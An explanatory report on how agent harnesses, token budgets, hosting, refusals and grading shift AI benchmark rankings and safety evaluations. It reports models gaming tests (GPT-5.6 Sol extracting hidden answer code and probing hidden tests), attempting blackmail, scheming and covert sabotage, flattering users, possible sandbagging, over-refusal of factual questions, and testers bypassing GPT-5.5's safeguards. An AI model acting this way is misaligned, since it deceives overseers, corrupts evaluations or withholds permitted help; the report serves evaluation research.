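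Moonshot's Kimi K3 fared worse in OpenHands, which ends a run when an agent repeats the same failing action. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found 48 runs that ended because Kimi kept sending an edit without its required content. In all, OpenHands stopped 55 runs for repetition, and only one of them scored above zero. On one task, Kimi completed its design but then sent the same malformed edit four times, and OpenHands ended the run before Kimi had written any code. Kimi passed that task in two other harnesses.

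### Models that changed places

Those runs came from a larger experiment. Li and colleagues put five models through four harnesses on three benchmarks, and added Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex, for 66 combinations in total. The benchmarks were TUA-Bench (120 tasks of general computer use through a terminal), ALE-CLI (99 professional tasks) and 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, which sets hard command-line problems. These are the Terminal-Bench scores, in per cent:

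| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1 | 34.9 | 30.2 | 41.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60.3 | 54.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3 | 42.9 | 31.7 | 41.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1 | 17.5 | 11.1 | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2 | 9.5 | 6.3 | 7.9 |

Claude led GPT by 7.9 points in OpenHands and trailed it by 30.2 in Pi, a setup advantage of 38.1 points. Their order also reversed on TUA-Bench, where Claude led in OpenHands and GPT led in the other three harnesses. On ALE-CLI, GPT was ahead in all four, but Kimi ranked last in OpenHands and second in openJiuwen.

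Li and colleagues counted only one run per task and didn't measure how much results vary between runs. Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could be luck. The 38-point shift is much harder to attribute to chance, since it is about three times its standard error even if the four scores are treated as independent samples.

Much of the variation came from how the harness handled failures. Pi sets no time limit on shell commands. In one task, Kimi started an image program that waited indefinitely for input. In Pi, Kimi received no further output before the 40-minute deadline and scored zero. In openJiuwen, the same mistake led to a timeout after five minutes, and Kimi diagnosed the problem and finished the task. Pi's lack of a time limit affected GPT less because GPT set its own limits on more than half of its shell commands there.

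It is unclear whether the invented fields that Ronacher saw in Pi contributed to Claude's poor result there. Ronacher didn't test Opus 5, and Li and colleagues compared whole harnesses, so their scores don't isolate the edit tool's effect.

A second study, *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ran every task four times, which makes its reversals harder to dismiss. It crossed four models with four harnesses on four benchmarks and three of the models on two more. With some extra reference systems and harder conditions, that came to 52,168 runs. These are average scores on 45 software repairs from SWE-bench, in per cent:

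| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 31.1 | 32.2 | 35.6 | 36.1 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.1 | 62.8 | 52.2 | 30.6 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 15.6 | 48.9 | 42.2 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15.0 | 22.2 | 25.0 | 26.7 |

DeepSeek came first in Codex, 5.6 points ahead of MiniMax, but trailed MiniMax by 30.6 points in OpenCode. Kimi fell from second place in OpenCode to last in Codex, partly because its runs in Codex often broke off or ended without anything to grade. The share that finished properly was 17.6 points lower than expected from the averages for Kimi and for Codex. On LOCA-Bench, a test of planning with long inputs, Kimi's runs in Codex finished properly more often than expected, so the two aren't simply incompatible.

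Runs that finish properly can also score poorly. On a set of multi-day office tasks, all of Kimi's runs in Codex ended normally but averaged a score of 12, compared with 70 in OpenCode. Such a wide gap may be due as much to how the researchers connected the harness to the benchmark as to the harness's design. Liu and Han cite an earlier comparison in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

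Reversals also occur outside programming. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, none from Anthropic or OpenAI, in both Claude Code and Codex on 98 scientific tasks.

| Model | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 47.4 | 40.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 47.0 | 32.9 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 32.0 | 37.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.1 | 37.6 |

GLM led Gemini by 24.9 points in Claude Code but trailed it by 4.7 in Codex. Average scores across the four models were almost the same in the two harnesses, so nearly all of the difference came from which model was paired with which harness.

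*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 agent runs across nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. On tasks that involve using websites, Claude models did better with Browser-Use, which automates a web browser, and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. A leaderboard that used only one of these tools would favour one company's models.

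### The company's own harness

A company can adapt its harness to its models and its models to its harness, so one might expect the pair to be the best combination. In the scores reported by Li and colleagues, that was true in only three of nine cases. DeepSeek makes one of the four general harnesses they tested, so its model has a home pairing too. The table gives the lead of each company's own harness over the best alternative, in points:

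| Pairing | TUA-Bench | ALE-CLI | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | +3.5 | +1.1 | −7.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | −2.7 | −2.2 | −4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in DeepSeek Harness | −10.7 | −10.3 | +1.6 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the companies, because the best of three or four alternatives after a single run also tends to be the luckiest. Luck could explain Codex's deficits on the first two benchmarks, but it is unlikely to explain DeepSeek's.

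METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) looked at the same question with software tasks of widely varying lengths. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the task length, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Its usual harnesses are ReAct (a simple loop) and Triframe (in which the model proposes and rates several actions before taking one). METR compared ReAct with Claude Code using Claude Opus 4.5, and Triframe with Codex using GPT-5.

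Neither company's harness did significantly better. When METR resampled its results at random to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples and Codex in 14.5%, where 50% would mean a tie. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result.

Claude Code and Codex are designed for users who check in on the work, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, even though no user was present to reply. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so even the general harnesses may suit one model more than the other.

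### Swapping the harness and running it again

Liu and Han doubt that harnesses affect success as much as such studies suggest. Most comparisons run each pairing of model and harness only once, and a second run can give a noticeably different score. To measure both the harness effect and this variation between runs, they tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a shell, and reran every model in at least one harness. They used tasks from SWE-bench Verified, divided into the 45 hardest and 447 others. The agents had no internet access, because in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen runs in early trials, the agent had looked up the real fix online.

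On the 45 hard tasks, switching the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same share as running the same harness again. Switching the model changed 26%. No harness led consistently, and each was the sole leader for two of the seven models. On the larger set, run with four models, eight of the twelve differences between two harnesses were within 5 points.

A single run can mislead. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other on the larger set in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a gap that was statistically significant on its own. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

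Liu and Han found exceptions. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on the larger set, likely because of a limit on the length of a single reply. When a reply hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue but OpenCode didn't, and 33 of the 34 OpenCode runs that ended this way failed. On the hard tasks, however, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. Despite these differences, the four models finished in the same order in all three harnesses on the larger set.

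The harness had a clearer effect on cost. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per task in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in solved tasks. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. The harness that sends the fewest tokens per step isn't always the cheapest, because a model may need more steps in it. DeepSeek V4 Flash used more tokens in total in mini-SWE-agent, where it took 141 steps, than in Claude Code, where it took 104.

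Vats and Golev found a similar pattern in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three harnesses on 50 terminal tasks. For a given model, success rates in any two harnesses differed by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest gap was clearly distinguishable from zero. The number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each harness also had a typical way of failing, which was the same with both models. This suggests that the harness affects models in general rather than giving a particular model an advantage.

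Small samples limit these reassuring results as much as the alarming ones. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks detects a 13-point difference only about half the time. An 8-point gap on 50 tasks is a difference of only four tasks. Their strongest evidence therefore comes from the larger set, where a single run can usually detect differences of about 5 points.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. *When Agents Fail* found that DeepSeek V4 Flash's scores on the software repairs varied by no more than 5 points across all four harnesses, which would fit with Liu and Han's results. The extreme swings came from MiniMax and Kimi, mostly in Codex and DeepAgents, and Liu and Han tested none of these models or harnesses. The studies roughly agree where they overlap. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in OpenCode solved 22% of 45 SWE-bench tasks in one and 24% in the other. A capable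 model seems to do about equally well across harnesses that report errors and continue interrupted replies. Large losses occur when a harness lacks a safeguard, such as a time limit, against one of the model's habits.

### Harness or model

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) claim in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that, for long tasks and leading models of similar ability, the harness often affects performance more than the model does. In one of their examples, six leading models using the same standard harness scored within 4.9 points of each other on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of software repair. Moving Claude Opus 4.5 from that harness to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points. They also cite Epoch AI, which found that switching the harness on SWE-bench Verified changes the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

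The Terminal-Bench scores in *Finding the Right Fit* allow a rough test if their variation is divided into the parts described at the start of this report.

| Models included | Model | Harness | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| Claude, GPT and GLM | 48% | 11% | 41% |

Across all five models, the choice of model mattered far more than anything else. Among the three strongest, the harness and the interaction together slightly outweighed the model, but the interaction figure in the last column includes noise, which a single run can't separate. The claim depends largely on the restriction to similar models, because the more similar the models are, the less variation the choice of model can explain.

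On other benchmarks, whether the model or the harness matters more varies. The harness mattered more on LOCA-Bench in *When Agents Fail*, where the four models' average scores ranged from 20 to 36 and the four harnesses' averages from 15 to 57. On Agents' Last Exam, a collection of professional tasks, Liu and Han cite a spread of 16.8 points between twelve models and 4.9 between five harnesses. The model also mattered more than the harness and the interaction combined in the medical study by Wang, Zhao and Ding.

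A harness can also change scores greatly without changing which model wins. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite results from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* in which moving from a specialised software-repair harness to a general one cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34% and GPT-5's from 46% to 12%. Both models lost 34 points, so the change favoured neither, and Claude led by 22 points on each harness. The drop would mislead only someone who compared scores from different harnesses.

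The same reasoning weakens the case for one of the ranking reversals that Zhang, Xu and colleagues report. Adding a search tool raised SWE-bench Pro scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points across models, and they report that this swapped the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Such a uniform gain could do that only if the two models were nearly tied or if only one of them received the tool.

Whether a harness-dependent lead is fair depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who will use Claude in Claude Code needs the score for that combination. Points lost to malformed edits are incidental for someone who wants to know how well a model programs, although coping with an unfamiliar tool is also useful and arguably something a general-purpose agent should be able to do.

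### The connection to the model

Testers usually access large models over the internet through a programming interface (API), and the version they use can affect the score. Many companies imitate an older OpenAI interface called Chat Completions, so testers can use the same code for models from several companies. But it may not support everything a model can do. OpenAI reports scores up to 3% higher on SWE-bench Verified with its newer Responses interface.

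Epoch AI cites a much larger figure from the Chinese company MiniMax. On tau-bench, in which an agent handles customer-service requests from a simulated user, MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one, Chat Completions. MiniMax made the measurement itself, and it covers only that company's models. If the difference is typical for MiniMax, a tester who used Chat Completions for every model to treat them equally would put MiniMax at a severe disadvantage.

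A model's score can also depend on which company hosts it. OpenAI and Anthropic control who serves their models, but anyone can host an openly available one, and the copies don't always behave alike. Besides the cut-off answers mentioned earlier, Epoch AI found that some hosts refused requests when traffic was heavy and others set a lower limit on answer length than they advertised. On Amazon's service, a setting that controls how long gpt-oss reasons never reached the model, so it performed the same at low, medium and high. In this trial, unlike in its normal tests, Epoch AI counted requests that still failed after several retries as wrong answers, so the differences between hosts look larger than they would on its published leaderboard.

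Hosts handled the recently released GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. New open models are therefore likely to look weakest in the first weeks after release, when testers are most eager to rank them. Kapoor and colleagues add that some hosts change the version of a model without notice while keeping the same name. They also report that services that pass requests to several hosts may use copies compressed to different degrees.

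Sending every request to the model's developer avoids some of these problems but not all. When Li and colleagues did this, connection errors still ended 25 of Kimi's 62 Terminal-Bench runs in Pi. They counted these runs as failures and attributed them to Pi, reasoning that a harness should recover from a dropped connection. Part of Kimi's low score there therefore came from connection errors rather than the model's programming or tool use.

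## Tests of dangerous capabilities: budgets, harnesses and refusals

A harness that drops the connection to a model lowers the model a few places on a coding leaderboard, but makes it look safer in a test of whether it could break into computer networks. Governments, AI companies and outside testers run such tests to decide whether a model is safe to release and what safeguards it needs, so a score that is too low can be more harmful than one that is too high. A developer also has less reason to complain about a handicap that makes its model look harmless.

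These scores inform decisions about risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets a "Critical" threshold for models that could improve AI by themselves. METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could complete half of all software tasks that take a person 2 hours and 42 minutes. It judged the model a low-risk step beyond its predecessor, partly because this result fit the existing trend. The strength of that argument depends on how well METR drew out the model's abilities, a process testers call elicitation.

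### Condensed records and larger budgets

Many of these tests concern computer attacks. In a *cyber range*, the agent must work through a simulated network in many steps. The record of a long attack may exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once, so some harnesses use *compaction*, which condenses the older parts of the record and keeps what the model still needs.

GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). A tester whose harness lacked compaction would have underestimated the model. OpenAI describes this effect only for GPT-5.5, so it is unknown whether compaction would help a competitor's model as much, or change which model scored higher.

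The evidence on budgets is better. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular reran some of their private cyber tests with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used compaction or something similar. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that all the models benefited, but those released in November 2025 gained more than older ones. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

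Because the models had the same type of harness, the unequal gains probably came from the models themselves. The measured effect of the setup differed between models, though the comparison was between older and newer models rather than between rival laboratories. If the newer models already lead with a small budget, as one would expect, a low limit understates their lead without reversing it.

Even 50 million tokens may be too few. OpenAI cites an AISI test on cyber ranges in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the limit. AISI saw the same with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. One of its ranges, The Last Ones, simulates the takeover of a network in 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The technology news site The Decoder reports that in AISI's chart of the results, older models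 such as GPT-4o stop making progress early, while Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber climb steeply beyond a million tokens. No model AISI tested finished the range with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Longer tasks need disproportionately more tokens. AISI examined 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks. According to The Decoder's summary, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person one minute, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. By these round figures, a task ten times as long takes very roughly fifty times as many tokens. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these often matter most for judging danger.

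However, a small budget doesn't always lower scores. On a set of narrower cyber tasks, AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest ones, which take people up to 12 hours, with only 2.5 million tokens. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 also barely changed when METR quadrupled Claude Code's budget. Evaluators can only find out whether a limit matters by raising it and checking whether the score changes.

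A single attempt with a larger budget is affordable. With the 50-million-token limit, an average run cost AISI about $10 and none cost as much as $60, while a few of Irregular's hardest challenges cost close to $100 a run. Testing becomes expensive when many tasks are each run several times. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that AISI warned in a July 2026 briefing that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

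Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. If a model succeeds once in 20 attempts at $10 each, a success costs $200. Many attackers could afford that, even though a 5% success rate looks reassuring. Cost per success also helps in comparing harnesses, since some use far more tokens than others to solve a task, as Vats and Golev found.

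### A cut-off that decides the order

In AISI's tests, success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. Over a limited range, that gives a simple formula:

> success rate = rate at 1 million tokens + gain per doubling × log₂(budget in millions of tokens)

Suppose laboratory A's model solves 30% of a set of attack tasks with a million tokens and gains 2 percentage points each time the token budget doubles. Laboratory B's model solves 15% with the same budget but gains 6 points per doubling.

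| Budget (tokens) | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30% | 15% | +15 |
| 4 million | 34% | 27% | +7 |
| 16 million | 38% | 39% | −1 |
| 64 million | 42% | 51% | −9 |

The two curves cross at about 13.5 million tokens. A tester who stops at 4 million will report that A's model is more dangerous by 7 points, while one who stops at 64 million will report that B's is more dangerous by 9. The setup advantage between those budgets is therefore 16 points. If a government required extra safeguards for any model that solved 45% of the tasks, only the tester with the larger budget would find that B's model needed them.

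Each tester scored correctly and gave the two models identical conditions. Which result is more useful depends on how much an attacker would spend. AISI found that models differ in how much they gain, which makes such a crossing plausible, but its comparison of older and newer models doesn't show one between two laboratories' latest models.

### Tasks that a model declines

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and tests of dangerous capabilities are full of requests that look harmful. A simple scoring program gives a model that refuses a task the same zero as a model that tries and fails.

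Suppose model C declines a third of the tasks and solves 60% of the rest, while model D attempts everything and solves 50%. C scores 40% overall and looks less capable than D. Leaving out the refused tasks would put C ahead at 60%, but that could overstate C's ability if the tasks that look alarming enough to refuse are also the hardest.

C's refusals do protect against misuse by ordinary users of the released product, and arguably should count, but they protect much less against experts. AISI's specialists found a way to phrase requests that bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI supplied. They then used Codex to build a harness that applied the technique throughout a long session. A low score caused by refusals would have been weak evidence of what such people could get the model to do.

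OpenAI recommends that testers report how many results were affected by refusals. Developers can also give testers a model that refuses less. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model and a "railfree" version, which, judging by its name, presumably lacked some of the usual safeguards. OpenAI gives no figures for how much refusals have lowered any model's score, so although refusals plausibly affect how different companies' models rank, the effect remains unmeasured.

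A model might also fail on purpose to avoid consequences it expects from a high score. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, told GPT-5.5 that doing well might lead its developers to remove the ability or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, which makes the result somewhat less reassuring.

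### METR's time horizon

Software ability matters for safety because a model that could do AI research unaided might speed up the development of still more capable models. METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of this ability. For most of its tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

> probability of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ]

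Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. If *h* is 4 hours and *b* is 1, the model should succeed on 20% of 16-hour tasks.

OpenAI recommends METR's method as an example of a suitably fixed setup. The tasks and scoring are the same for every model, but the harness can differ. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's staff first try each model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a harness that works for it, and fix faults that would cause spurious failures. They then run each of the main tasks six times, within limits on tokens and time. This is probably fairer than using one harness for every model, but it makes the result depend on how well the staff understand each model, and nobody has measured how large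 that effect is.

Critics have asked whether the companies' own harnesses would give higher estimates. In the comparison described in the previous section, METR found no significant advantage for Claude Code with Opus 4.5 or for Codex with GPT-5. It gave each model the same budget in both harnesses, 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. It also rescored some runs because the scoring program had rejected correct answers containing spaces or line breaks. The comparison left out GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that might suit Codex better, though METR's researcher doubted that it would more than double the time horizon.

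To test open models, which include most of the leading Chinese ones, METR also has to find a company that hosts them correctly and reliably and won't store METR's private tasks. Epoch AI's trials showed that hosts can cut off answers or ignore settings. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a bad host would make an open model look safer than it is, because anyone who downloaded the model and ran it properly would have its full ability. It is unknown whether, or how much, this has affected METR's estimates.

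### Successes through cheating

Some models complete tasks by exploiting a fault in the test. The decision on how to score this cheating is part of the test setup, and it can change the result more than any harness in METR's comparison did. GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR's reviewers stopped counting successes that came from cheating.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its ReAct harness. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests would check. METR (2026) calculated its time horizon in three ways:

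| Runs with cheating count as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (left out) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The rule could decide where the model ranks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours put it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of the published estimates for both. A fair comparison would require METR to apply the same rule to the Claude models, but GPT-5.6 Sol would probably gain the most because it cheated so often.

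METR usually counts a run as a failure if the model cheated. In a safety test, this can make a model that cheats often look less capable than it is, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting those runs as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. But finding an exploitable flaw in a test environment is also a skill, and it matters a good deal when the worry is that a model might escape its restrictions.

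METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors and couldn't fully automate AI research. That conclusion therefore relied partly on the developer's own tests. METR also believes that the wording of tasks and harness prompts affects how often models cheat. If so, two harnesses could produce different time horizons for the same model even if neither helps it program better.

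### Running out of difficult tasks

Estimates for the strongest models would be imprecise even if no model cheated. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Fitting the curve requires tasks that the model usually fails, because they show where its success rate drops below half. When METR released the expanded Time Horizon 1.1 suite in January 2026, it acknowledged that the suite contained relatively few tasks the latest models couldn't do. By May, METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

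Two very strong models may therefore differ in ability without the test detecting it, or may swap ranks because of a handful of long tasks. AISI has the same difficulty with its narrow cyber tasks, where near-perfect scores left Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 with very wide upper error bars. Adding harder tasks is slow. METR's existing human timings took several researcher-years to collect and are still incomplete, according to a reply in the discussion of *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*.

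METR published new results in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the abilities useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones, and more open-ended tasks. The models were weaker at work that required judgement than at coding. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

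Open-ended tasks come closer to the judgement that research requires, such as choosing which question to study next. Reinforcement learning has improved models most where a program can check the answer, so a test made up only of checkable tasks may exaggerate how close models are to automating research. But people have to grade open-ended tasks, so the choice of graders becomes part of the setup, as it is when voters rank chatbots.

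## Comparing the behaviour of models from different labs

Safety researchers also want to know how often a model chooses to deceive or flatter people, refuse reasonable requests or break rules. Such tendencies are harder to measure than abilities. Completing a hard task once shows that a model can do it, so testers of ability look for the setup that produces the model's best work, but there is no equivalent setup for measuring a tendency. If a model lies in 40% of the runs of one fictional story and never in another, its ranking depends on which stories the testers wrote.

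In its May 2026 guidance for outside testers, OpenAI explains how to choose a harness for tests of ability and of safeguards, but leaves open how to test for harmful tendencies. In a footnote, it calls for more work on how the harness affects such tests, because a harness that lets a model work for longer may also change the kinds of unintended behaviour that appear.

### Two labs exchange models

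In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house tests on each other's public models, publishing the results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer directly, and o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering. The Claude models can work either way. Both labs relaxed some of the filters normally applied to their models. Heise's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* notes that the testers reached the models through programming interfaces, so the results describe the GPT models and not ChatGPT.

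According to a summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Anthropic used three methods:

- Agents built on Claude generated thousands of long simulated conversations in unusual situations.
- An investigator agent examined each model in 50 separate investigations of about 100 turns.
- Hand-written stories gave a model the motive and opportunity to do something harmful, such as blackmail someone or leak documents.

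Neither OpenAI's models nor Anthropic's were consistently better behaved. o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures, but OpenAI's other three models were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with harmful plans. Every model flattered users to some extent, and Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were the most likely to end up endorsing a user's delusions. All of the models would attempt blackmail if the scenario gave them a strong enough reason.

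Anthropic's SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can secretly sabotage its work, shows how ability can be confused with tendency. The Claude models succeeded more often, but mainly because they were better at long tasks of any kind. After allowing for general ability, o4-mini was relatively effective at sabotage.

OpenAI (2025) ran a different set of tests:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
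| Following the operator's instructions when the user pushes against them | Both Claude models slightly ahead of o3 and further ahead of the rest |
| Resisting attempts to obtain prohibited content | o3 and o4-mini slightly ahead of Claude; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 clearly behind |
| Tutoring in mathematics without giving away the answer | o3, o4-mini and Sonnet 4 without reasoning did well; Opus 4 with reasoning was far behind Sonnet 4 |
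| Answering factual questions without web access | Claude declined up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini answered far more and made more errors |
| Scheming: 13 stories that tempt an agent to cheat or lie, 100 runs each | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least; Opus 4 with reasoning and o4-mini did poorly |

### Tests built around one lab's models

OpenAI warned that the comparisons weren't exact, because it knew its own models much better than Anthropic's and had changed its tests as little as possible. A lab usually develops its safety tests by looking for its own models' weaknesses, which puts those models at a disadvantage rather than the advantage one might expect.

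In the test of conflicting instructions, for example, OpenAI gave Claude the same messages that people hired to find faults had used to lead particular OpenAI models astray. OpenAI expected Claude to do well for this reason. Such a test puts the original models at a disadvantage, as a benchmark does when its makers keep only the questions that a particular model missed. It also leaves a rival's weak points hidden, because nobody looked for them.

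OpenAI and Apollo Research had likewise developed almost all the scheming stories against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, chiefly o3-mini. Yet OpenAI's and Anthropic's models schemed about equally often. Perhaps the larger models didn't share o3-mini's weaknesses, or perhaps OpenAI's models would have schemed less than Anthropic's on a neutral set of stories. Only stories developed against Claude, or against neither company's models, could help distinguish these explanations.

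The choice of prompts in the tutoring test could affect how the models compare. Sonnet 4 held firm when a student appealed to outside authority or to sympathy, but was more likely to give way when told that the rules had changed. o3 showed the opposite pattern. Including more appeals to authority and fewer claims about new rules would therefore improve Sonnet 4's results relative to o3's.

Some differences came from the interfaces. Both companies' models accept a system message, in which whoever runs the service gives standing instructions. OpenAI's models also accept a separate developer message. When OpenAI put the tutoring rules in both messages, o3's score rose above 0.98 and GPT-4.1's above 0.75, where 1 is perfect. Claude had no equivalent to the developer message, so OpenAI used only system messages in the comparison. This treated the models identically, but it understates how well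 GPT-4.1 would follow the rules in a product that used both.

Reasoning was another setting where neither on nor off was a neutral choice. OpenAI turned it on for Claude in most tests. Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning on, and the Claude models also did worse with it on in one test of safeguards. If OpenAI had left reasoning off by default, it would have reported better behaviour from Anthropic's models on those tests.

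Anthropic's tests had the reverse problem. Most of them handled tool use as plain text, against OpenAI's advice for its interface, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. The effect on a safety score is hard to predict, since an agent that uses its tools badly may also fail to do any harm. Some of the tests also relied on *prefill*, in which the tester writes the start of the model's reply and the model continues it. OpenAI doesn't offer this function to outsiders. Even where prefill is available, models can sometimes tell that they didn't write the opening, which is a substantial confound for some methods, according to research published by AISI. Frontier models sometimes disowned the inserted text, depending on the dataset and on small traces of formatting.

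### Polite refusals marked as failures

Both labs used language models as graders. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score the results, which could favour Claude if, like many judge models, it gives higher scores to answers from its own model family. The summary does not estimate the size of any such effect.

OpenAI's report has better evidence on grading. Its test of resistance to prohibited requests used 60 questions, each in about 20 variations. The automatic grader placed Claude slightly behind o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the apparent failures, OpenAI's researchers concluded that most of this gap came from grading errors. The grader recognised blunt refusals but often missed tactful ones. When a prejudiced landlord asked how to turn tenants away, Sonnet 4 declined outright and passed. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria and advised applying them equally, and the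 grader marked that as a failure.

Such errors affected every model but were more common for Claude, so the test setup favoured OpenAI's models. The scoring rule probably increased their effect, because it measured how each model did against the most harmful tenth of the attempts, and a safe reply wrongly marked as harmful is likely to fall in that tenth. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were still clearly behind after allowing for the errors.

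Some scoring faults affect all models equally. In one conversation, the system message required the model to speak only in poems, and the user then described a friend's dangerous allergic reaction. All the models gave medical advice in plain prose. The test counted this as a failure to follow the system message, although OpenAI agreed that it was the right thing to do. Every model lost the point, so the fault did not change the ranking.

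### Wrong answers and declined questions

Which lab's models refuse more often depends on the test. In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's o3 refused inappropriately in about 4% of extreme cases, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. In OpenAI's tests of factual knowledge, Claude refused far more often. The two results don't conflict, because declining a request that looks harmful has little to do with declining a question whose answer one doesn't know.

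The factual tests have a problem that better grading can't solve. Suppose lab A's model answers 30% of the questions and gets 90% of those right, while lab B's model answers 90% and gets 70% of those right.

| Share of all questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 27% | 63% |
| Wrong | 3% | 27% |
| Declined | 70% | 10% |

A looks nine times safer if the benchmark reports wrong answers, but B looks more than twice as good if it reports right answers. Both metrics are flawed when used alone, because a model that declined every question would never be wrong, and one that guessed at every question would get some extra answers right.

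One could combine the two by deciding how much a wrong answer costs relative to the value of a right one:

> score = right answers − *c* × wrong answers

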